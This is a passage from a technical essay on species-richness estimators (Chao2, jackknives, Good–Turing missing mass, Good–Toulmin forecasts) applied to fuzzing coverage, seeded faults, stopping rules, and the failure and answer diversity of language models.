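Böhme's *STADS* included a first test on fuzzing data, covering six programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and Böhme reported a reasonably low bias. According to Liyanage and colleagues, however, that test treated whatever the fuzzer had found after 24 hours as everything there was to find. In their 2023 study, they first checked whether coverage really levels off, by plotting it against the logarithm of time for 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, each running for a week. For 22 programs the coverage rose in a straight line throughout, and only one program, jsoncpp, showed any sign of levelling off.

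In these tests of the estimators, the "species" are basic blocks, stretches of code that always run from beginning to end without branching. The blocks stand in for failures, but they are far more numerous and one input reaches many of them at once, so the results do not carry over directly to a list of bugs. Because nobody repairs a block after it is found, a fuzzer can reach it again and again, which provides the frequency counts that bug lists usually lack.

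Liyanage and colleagues compared seven estimators: Chao2, its bias-corrected form, iChao2, ICE, ICE-1 and the first two jackknives. They began with five small programs of 173 to 570 lines, on which the fuzzer AFL++ stopped finding new blocks within a million inputs. They took the number of blocks it had reached as the true total and repeated each campaign at least 990 times.

At first, every estimator gave estimates that were too low. On two of the programs, the fuzzer got stuck for a long time at a condition that few inputs satisfied, and the estimates stayed at the same low level until it got past it. The estimates overshot shortly before the fuzzer reached everything, then settled. After the early stages, the estimates from every estimator except iChao2 were on average no more than 15% too high. The two jackknives had the smallest bias and variance, and iChao2 had the largest.

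The true totals in this test are slightly uncertain. For the program `replace`, the fuzzer reached 104 blocks, while a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, counted 228 as reachable. Such tools count many blocks that no input can reach. But if very rare inputs can reach even a few of the other 124, the benchmark is too low, and estimators that add little to the observed count look more accurate than they are.

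### A day's estimate against a week's results

Nobody knows the true number of reachable blocks in six larger programs. Liyanage and colleagues ran 30 week-long campaigns on each program and calculated the estimates at several points, so early estimates could be checked against later results to see if they were too low. The table gives averages and includes four of the seven estimators.

| Program | Reached in a day | Chao2 | ICE | First-order jackknife | Second-order jackknife | Reached in a week |
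|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 16,241 | 15,362 | 15,428 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,836 | 6,629 | 6,439 | 6,551 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 486 | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,254 | 4,004 | 4,046 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,105 | 2,871 | 2,963 | 3,056 |

Seven estimators applied to six programs gave 42 estimates after one day, and by the end of the week the fuzzer had exceeded all but four, which were all for readelf. Liyanage and colleagues call the exceeded estimates "false peaks", after mountain summits that turn out to have a higher one behind them. For ffmpeg, a video-processing tool, the seven one-day estimates of the total ranged from 15,362 to 17,237 blocks, but six days later the fuzzer had reached 22,555. For gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven estimators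 indicated after one day that nothing was left to find, but the fuzzer went on to find more.

Logarithmic growth alone would produce such false peaks, because Chao's formula then adds only what the tester would find by testing 2.7 times as long, and a week is seven times as long as a day. On ffmpeg, the difference between the first-order jackknife and the number of blocks reached, which equals the number of singletons, averaged 66 after the first day. If runs were independent and detection probabilities fixed, the chance of finding something new could only fall, so six more days at the same speed should have added at most six times that number, or about 400 new blocks, on average. They added more than 7,000. On jasper the corresponding limit was about 270 and the increase was 625. Rare blocks alone can't explain such large increases, so the adaptive bias of greybox fuzzers probably accounts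 for much of the excess.

Early in the campaign on jasper, an image library, Chao2 instead gave an overestimate. After 15 minutes the fuzzer had reached 3,560 blocks and Chao2's estimate of the total averaged 11,213, but after a week the fuzzer had reached only 4,584. The two jackknife estimates imply an average of about 271 singletons and only ten doubletons at 15 minutes, and Chao's formula gives thousands of unseen blocks for such counts. By the end of the week all seven estimates were between 4,584 and 4,586.

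The week's results do not prove that 11,213 was too high, because the missing blocks might still turn up. A longer campaign can only prove an estimate too low, by exceeding it. On freetype2, a font library, Chao2 gave 7,456 blocks after three hours and 6,836 after a day, and the fuzzer then reached 7,204 within the week, so the earlier estimate may have been the better one. If runs are independent, Chao2 computed from expected counts should not fall as the campaign continues, so a drop like this again suggests chance or dependence between inputs.

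### Resampling the week's results

To separate the effect of rare blocks from that of coverage feedback, Liyanage and colleagues built an artificial population from each week-long campaign. They set each block's probability to its share of all block hits in the campaign, then drew new samples from this fixed distribution. The draws are independent, so there is no adaptive bias, and the true number of blocks is the number that the real campaign reached.

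The false peaks remained. Until the campaign reached about a tenth of the length needed to reach every block, the estimates contained almost no information about the total. Most were far too low, although Chao2, ICE and ICE-1 were far too high for a time after the first few thousand inputs. After that stage, every estimator came within 3% of the true number, with the jackknives again the most accurate and iChao2 again the least. Liyanage and colleagues give the example of a fuzzer that needs 30 days to reach everything. The jackknife would estimate the total to within 3% after about three days.

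The jackknife did best in both tests with a known answer, although unlike Chao's formula it guarantees no bound. This has a lot to do with how the tests define the truth. A block counts only if a finished campaign reached it, so no block can be extremely rare relative to the length of that campaign. Suppose the rarest block appears ten times on average by the time the fuzzer has reached everything. A tenth of the way there, its expected count λ is 1, and it adds exactly 1 to the first-order jackknife on average, which is correct. A hundredth of the way there, λ is 0.1 and the block adds only 0.19. This is why the jackknife is accurate over the last tenfold increase in campaign length but gives so little indication of the missing blocks before that.

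The jackknife also varies less because it adds and subtracts counts, while Chao's formula divides by the number of doubletons. After a week on ffmpeg, the average campaign had about 219 singletons and 308 doubletons. Putting these averages into Chao's formula gives 78 unseen blocks, but the actual Chao2 estimates averaged about 8,500 blocks above the number reached, and iChao2 averaged 75,424 blocks in total. A few campaigns must have had many singletons and hardly any doubletons, which easily happens when one input reaches hundreds of new blocks together. A single campaign with 700 singletons and no doubletons would raise the average Chao2 estimate over all 30 campaigns by about 8,000 blocks, but the average first-order jackknife estimate by only 23.

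The jackknife's small additions are an advantage when little is missing but become a handicap when a lot is. In the one-day estimates for the six real programs, all 12 jackknife figures were below what the fuzzer reached within the week, and whenever the methods disagreed, Chao2 was higher than either jackknife. The taxi data gave the same result, with Chao's formula clearly better on samples that contained between 18% and 45% of the taxis. To choose between the two methods on this evidence, a tester would need to know roughly what share of the failure types had already appeared, which is what the tester is using the estimate to find out.

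### Tests on seeded faults

Liyanage and different co-authors later criticised both ways of establishing the true answer in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025). They object that small programs lack the complexity of real ones, and that resampling assumes that the unexplored part of a program is much like the explored part. Besides using the generated parsers already described, they plan to run a check on 32 real programs that doesn't require knowing the true answer. Testers of fuzzers often group inputs by time and record which blocks appeared in each interval. The length of the interval is arbitrary, so a reliable estimator should give about the same total for 15-minute and one-hour intervals.

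*Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants* (Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimators to seeded faults. In mutation analysis, a tool makes many small changes to a program and the tester counts how many of them the tests detect. A test can detect a change from a × d to a / d, but no test can detect a change from b × c to c × b, because the result is the same. The paper investigated whether the estimators give the correct number of changes that are detectable in principle. The sampling units were tests, which can be grouped by test method or test class.

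Disagreement between groupings is a good reason to distrust an estimate, because it suggests that the runs depend on each other. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the system with 100 failure types, Chao2 applied to expected counts gives 41.7, less than half the true number, whether the tester counts the 1,000 runs singly or in 100 blocks of ten.

### Outputs and failures of AI models

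Researchers have recently begun to use these estimators on language models, mostly to count the different meanings that a model's answers to one question may have. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adapts coverage-based estimators for this purpose. The samples are much smaller than in fuzzing. If the meanings follow Zipf's law and there are five or more, ten answers will miss at least one meaning on average. In so small a sample, every answer may have a different meaning. The estimated coverage is then zero, and the adapted version has to handle that case separately.

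*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses real failures from 5,001 sessions in which people used AI coding agents on public software projects. A language model identified and described the failures, and clustering the descriptions produced 538 categories. Li and colleagues treated 4,961 of the sessions as the whole population and drew from them with replacement, so they knew the true chance of meeting a new category at every step. This chance fell from about 15% to below 10% as they drew 3,000 sessions. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the upper limit they calculated stayed above the true chance throughout.

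The limit applies to the probability of a new failure, not to the number of categories. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) likewise uses Good and Turing's method to estimate the probability that a deployed machine-learning system will encounter situations for which it has too little data.

In Li and colleagues' data, about 15% of 4,961 sessions, or roughly 740, were failures. They were spread over 538 categories, so probably more than half of the categories appeared in only one session each. Chao's formula would add well over a hundred categories to such a list. Some of the single-session categories may be duplicates that the clustering failed to merge, which would make that figure too high. In the resampled population, the true number of categories is set at 538, and none is rarer than one in 4,961 sessions. The agents themselves may have any number of rarer failure types.

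## What can be bounded from above instead

Test results can put an upper bound on how often unseen failure types will occur, even though they cannot put one on how many such types exist. They can bound the chance that the next run reveals a new type, the number of new types that a moderate amount of further testing will reveal, and the detection probability of the most common unseen type. Nearly undetectable types make estimates of the total number of types unreliable, but they have little effect on these bounds because they hardly ever appear.

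### The missing mass

Lee (2025), in *The Magic of Statistics for Software Testing*, uses the term "residual risk" for the missing mass. The estimate, f_1/n, is about 0.008 in the running example.

Its accuracy is easy to work out if the types occur independently. A type with detection rate λ adds (λ + λ²)e^(−λ)/n² to the expected squared error of f_1/n. For an occasional type this is 0.74/n², but for a rare type it is only 0.01/n². Over all types the sum is

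(E(f_1) + 2E(f_2)) / n²,

and its square root, the typical error, is 0.0039 in the example. A tester with 8 singletons and 4 doubletons gets √16/1,000 = 0.004 from the notes alone, and an approximate 95% upper limit on the missing mass of 0.015. If 6,000 even rarer types replaced the sixty rare ones, the true richness would be 6,040, but the typical error would still be 0.0039.

Guarantees that hold for every system are looser. In *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026) assume that each draw shows exactly one outcome, which in testing could be one failure type or no failure. They prove that the mean squared error of f_1/n is then at most 5/(n − 2), whatever the probabilities. They compare the set of types unseen after n runs with the sets that would be unseen if one or two runs were left out. If leaving out a run seldom changes the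 set much, the leave-one-out average must be close to the current missing mass. Leaving out a run makes a type unseen only if no other run triggered it, and the missing mass then rises by p_i. The expected rise is therefore Σ p_i²(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Since p(1 − p)^(n−1) is at most about 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, and the p_i sum to one, the expected rise is also at most about 1/(en).

After 1,000 runs, the bound 5/(n − 2) allows a typical error of 0.07. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that Herbert Robbins had already proved a sharper bound, 1/n, which allows 0.03, still four times the missing mass in the example. Their other bound, 4N/(n − 2)², is tighter when the number of possible outcomes, N, is small. It allows 0.02 in the example, where the possible outcomes are the hundred failure types and "no failure". The general bounds are loose here because they also cover systems in which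 nearly every run shows a different type, whereas four in five runs in the example trigger no failure.

With very few runs, even f_1/n can be badly wrong. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, work with samples of about ten answers from a language model, for which Robbins's bound allows a typical error of 0.32. They cite a proof that the worst-case squared error cannot be much below 0.608/n in large samples, which leaves little room for a better guarantee. If all ten answers differ, f_1/n gives a missing mass of 1. Their alternative divides an assumed missing mass equally among the unseen answers, calculates the missing mass one would then expect, and looks for a value at which the two are equal. It beat several other methods on small samples, but it needs an estimate of the number of unseen answers, so it cannot give an upper bound that holds whatever that number is.

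### New types in further testing

The missing mass also gives an upper bound on the average number of new types found in the next m runs. The chance of finding a new type can only fall as testing continues, so this average is at most m times the missing mass, or about 8 for the next 1,000 runs in the example.

Good and G. H. Toulmin found a formula in 1956 that takes the decline into account. If the tester makes r times as many runs again, the expected number of new types is

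Σ e^(−λ_i) (1 − e^(−rλ_i)).

Each term is the chance that a type has not appeared so far but will appear in the further runs. Expanding the second factor in powers of rλ_i turns each part of the sum into an expected frequency count, which gives

r f_1 − r² f_2 + r³ f_3 − r⁴ f_4 + …

On expected counts the series is exact, however much the rates differ. For another 1,000 runs (r = 1) it gives 5.2 new types.

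A real campaign gives a much less certain answer. When r = 1, the series is the number of types seen an odd number of times minus the number seen an even number of times. Each of the twenty common types therefore adds or subtracts 1 roughly at random, although none of them has a bearing on what is still unseen. Eriksson's formula gives the squared error as the expected number of new types plus the sum of r^(2k) f_k. In the example this total is 38.5, so the forecast is 5.2 with a typical error of 6.2. For only 500 more runs, the forecast is 3.2 with a typical error of 2.3.

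Eriksson also shows how to turn this error into a prediction interval for r up to 1, a problem that had been open. The proof covers large samples in which each run shows at most one type. For a tester with 33 types and a forecast of 5, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 17. No forecast can have a worst-case mean squared error less than half that of Good and Toulmin's. Eriksson also supports the formula with a consistency requirement. If two expeditions visit places with no species in common, their separate forecasts should add up to the forecast from their combined data. Among methods that meet this requirement and depend only on the frequency counts and r, Good and Toulmin's is the only one whose worst-case error grows more slowly than that of always predicting zero.

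Once r exceeds 1, its powers dominate the Good–Toulmin forecast. For 2,000 more runs, where r = 2, a type seen 15 times adds 2^15 = 32,768 to the forecast and one seen 16 times subtracts 65,536. Most campaigns in the example include at least one type seen that often. Chatterjee and colleagues connect this with their own method, since leaving out one run barely changes f_1/n but can greatly change the Good–Toulmin forecast.

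Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu reduced the problem by giving the later terms progressively less weight. For 1,000 runs and r = 2, their recommended weights leave only

1.75f_1 − 2f_2 + f_3.

This gives 7.9 on expected counts, where the true value is 7.5, and the typical error falls to about 7 types. They also proved that no method can forecast reliably for every system much beyond log n times the original effort, which after 1,000 runs means about 7,000 more. The best possible worst-case error, as a fraction of the number of further runs, shrinks no faster than n^(−c/r) for some constant c. This equals e^(−c log(n)/r), which is small only while r is well below log n. Measuring error this way is also lenient, since an error of 1% over 7,000 further runs would be 70 failure types.

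Eriksson explains why such a limit should exist. A forecast for one more run is the missing mass, and a forecast for infinitely many runs is the number of unseen types. As r grows, the forecast gradually changes from a question that can be answered from the data to one that cannot.

Within the limit, Eriksson proposes choosing the weights by numerical optimisation to minimise a bound on the worst-case error. In simulations with 1,000 draws and forecasts for 5,000 more, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true number 94.9% of the time when 10,000 species followed Zipf's law, compared with 0.7% for intervals built in the same way around the older smoothed forecast. The new intervals contained the true number only 78.3% of the time when 5,000 species were equally common, because they ignore bias.

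Failure types that tend to occur together make forecasting harder. If a run can trigger up to B types, the worst-case squared error grows with B². In Eriksson's extreme example, all the animals on an island live in one cave, so an expedition finds either every species or none. Nobody yet has a satisfactory prediction interval for strongly linked types. A tester can count the pairs of types that first appeared in the same run. If there are few such pairs compared with the number of types, the links probably matter little.

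For forecasts further ahead, Eriksson assumes a power-law tail and uses f_1/S_obs as its exponent, which gives

S_obs × ((1 + r)^(f_1/S_obs) − 1).

If the power law is accurate enough, this method can work far beyond log n times the original effort. The table shows the method's results for the tester with 33 types and 8 singletons. It also shows the true expected numbers for the systems with 100 and 640 types, which produce almost identical results in the first 1,000 runs.

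| Further runs | Power-law forecast | New types, system with 100 | New types, system with 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 9,000 | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| 99,000 | 68 | 45 | 64 |
| 999,000 | 143 | 67 | 386 |

The million-run forecast is more than twice the true number for one system and less than half of it for the other, so it is not an upper bound.

Eriksson compared the methods on the words of *Hamlet*, butterfly records, DNA fragments, packs of trading cards and messages on a social network. The power-law forecasts were not consistently better, even at long range. For the messages, the results in the original order were very different from those after shuffling, which suggests that the pattern of messages changed over time. A tester can check for the same problem by forecasting the second half of a campaign from the first.

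### The most common unseen type

The missing mass does not show how probability is divided among the unseen types, so a tester may also want an upper limit on the detection probability of any one of them. In the example, the largest such probability is almost always 0.001, because a few occasional types are still unseen after 1,000 runs.

For one type chosen in advance, the answer is the "rule of three" from medical statistics. A type with probability p stays unseen through n runs with a chance of about e^(−np), which is below 5% if p is more than 3/n. If there are up to M types, any of which might be the one that stays hidden, the tester can divide the 5% among them. With an accepted error rate of α, the limit is

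log(M/α) / n.

For α = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, this limit is 0.0076 if M is 100 and 0.012 if M is 10,000. Because M appears only inside a logarithm, a very rough figure for it is good enough. Even setting M to 4.3 billion, the number of possible values of a 32-bit input, gives a limit of 0.025, although the same figure gave a useless limit on the number of types. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn against replacing M with the number of unseen types. The limit would then fail more often than α allows, because the same data would determine both which types it covers and how strict it is.

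If every run shows exactly one outcome, M is unnecessary, because the outcomes' probabilities sum to one and at most 100 of them can be 0.01 or more. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) uses this to limit the probability of each unseen type without knowing the number of types. For 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.0078. One of the paper's motivating examples is a count of 58 new cancers among Māori women under 30 in New Zealand, which included only 37 of the study's 75 cancer types. Painsky's formula limits each of the other types to about 9% of such cancers, compared with 12.6% from the formula with M = 75.

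A test run that can trigger several failure types at once has no such fixed total. Colombi and colleagues prove that if M is unknown, no useful limit can depend on n alone, because there might be so many fairly common types that some would escape by chance. But a system like that would produce a great many detections, and the tester can count those. Let T be the sum of all the detection probabilities, which the tester estimates by detections per run. The chance that any type with a probability of at least b stays unseen is then at most

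(T/b) × e^(−nb).

With T = 0.2206, this falls to 5% at b = 0.0065. Colombi and colleagues use a different derivation and allow for error in the estimate of T. Their limit for the running example is 0.0069, which is lower than the 0.0076 for a tester who knows there are at most 100 types. They also show that any method valid for all systems must sometimes give a limit nearly this high, roughly 0.0064 for the same T. The limit is about seven times the true value because it has to hold for much less favourable systems than this one.

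They also give a second data-dependent limit for a known M, which gives less weight to types that have appeared often. It barely helps here because most of the hundred types have never appeared. As a rule of thumb for 95% limits, they recommend the version for unknown M whenever T is less than (M/n) × log(20M). In the example, T is well below this threshold of 0.76.

Cancer genetics has an enormous number of types. Databases already list billions of human genetic variants, and tumour samples keep revealing new mutations at an almost constant rate. For the four cancers that Colombi and colleagues plot, the limit still implies that every unseen variant occurs in fewer than 5% of patients, and for breast cancer the limit is close to 1%.

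### When to stop testing

These limits can tell a tester when to stop. An early rule came from proofreading. According to *Software Testing* (Yen, Banks and colleagues, 1998), Starr showed in 1974 that a proofreader should stop once the number of remaining errors is no more than b/(aλ), where b is the cost of one unit of searching, a is the average value of finding an error, and λ is the rate at which the search finds each one. The number of remaining errors times λ is the rate of new discoveries, so the rule is to stop once the expected gain from the next unit of searching is no more than its cost.

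Yen and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapted the rule to software but had to estimate the total number of bugs, and the usual estimate was sometimes infinite. A tester who counts repeat failures can instead estimate the rate of new discoveries as f_1/n, which doesn't require the total or equal rates. In the simulations by Yen and colleagues, finding an average bug justified 200 units of searching. If finding a new failure type justified 200 runs in our running example, testing would stop when the missing mass fell to 0.005, after about 1,500 runs, with about 64 of the 100 types still unseen.

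A tester needs the recapture debugging that Nayak proposed to count repeats after a repair. In 1993, Chao, Ma and Yang developed stopping rules for it that allow bugs to have different failure rates and weigh the bugs expected to remain against the cost of testing. Yang and Chao later compared rules for reaching a required reliability and rules for stopping when further gains no longer justify the cost. In their simulations, two new rules derived from the cost calculation were more stable than the others across many kinds of bug populations. Some older rules also worked well when the software had many bugs with very low failure rates.

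Colombi and colleagues use a different stopping rule. The tester chooses the smallest probability that matters, say 0.001, and continues until the upper limit on the probability of any unseen type falls to that value. In the example this takes about 7,600 runs if the tester knows that there are at most 100 types, and about 8,600 if not. By then, with 95% confidence, every type with a probability above 0.001 has appeared, although about 55 rare types have not. Stopping at 99% sample coverage would take only about 2,500 runs, but would leave roughly an 80% chance that at least one occasional type was still missing.

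Strictly, the 95% guarantee applies only when the number of runs is chosen in advance. With the simple formula, the tester can calculate the stopping point before starting, so the guarantee holds. The limit for unknown M depends on the results, and each check after a run is another chance for it to be wrong. But in the simulations by Colombi and colleagues, the chance of stopping too early stayed at or below 5%.

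In those simulations, Colombi and colleagues also relabelled up to 0.5% of detections as false singletons, new species that appeared only once. With such errors, a coverage rule never stops if the required coverage is too high, because the errors keep producing singletons. Their own rules were hardly affected. A misfiled repeat changes a detection's label but not the total number of detections, and the limit for unknown M uses only that total.

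Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, had to decide how many times to put the same question to a language model. They continue until one more query would barely reduce the missing mass, and estimate the reduction by

2f_2 / t²

after t queries. In the running example, the corresponding figure is 0.0000075 per run. Because the threshold is the same for every question, the rule spends more queries on those where another answer is likely to help. Its weakness is that f_2 is zero when all the answers so far are different, so the estimated gain is zero even though there may be many more to find.

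The model's answers then go into a set that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the correct answer may not have appeared yet, Noorani and colleagues add an "everything else" label, which makes the set certain to contain the correct answer but uninformative. They set the cut-off using questions with known answers, so the guarantee holds even if the missing mass estimates are poor, as long as the new questions are of the same kind. On grade-school mathematics problems at the 95% level, 16% of their sets included the label, compared with 70% and 61% for two earlier methods with the same average number of queries.

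### Rare failures in heavy use

A limit that looks strict after 1,000 runs may still allow many failures once a product is in use. Each rare type in the example has a 99% chance of being absent from the 1,000 runs. Over a million uses that resemble the test runs, however, each rare type should occur about ten times, and the sixty together about 600 times. All the types still unseen after 1,000 runs would together cause about 8,000 failures. A tester who knew that there were at most 100 types would need 7.6 million runs, with no repairs during them, to be 95% confident that no unseen type has a probability above one in a million.

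None of these limits reflects how serious a failure is. Yen and colleagues warn that if the first bugs found are all minor, Starr's rule will underestimate the value of finding more, and testing may end disastrously early. They recommend drawing on experience with similar projects when estimating that value.

A tester could try to include severity by adding up the costs of the singletons, instead of counting them, and dividing by the number of runs. By the same leave-one-out argument, the result is on average almost exactly the expected cost per run of all unseen types. But suppose one of the rare types costs $1 million each time it occurs, and its expected cost is $10 per run. In 99% of test campaigns it does not appear and adds nothing to the estimate, and in nearly all the others it adds $1,000 per run.
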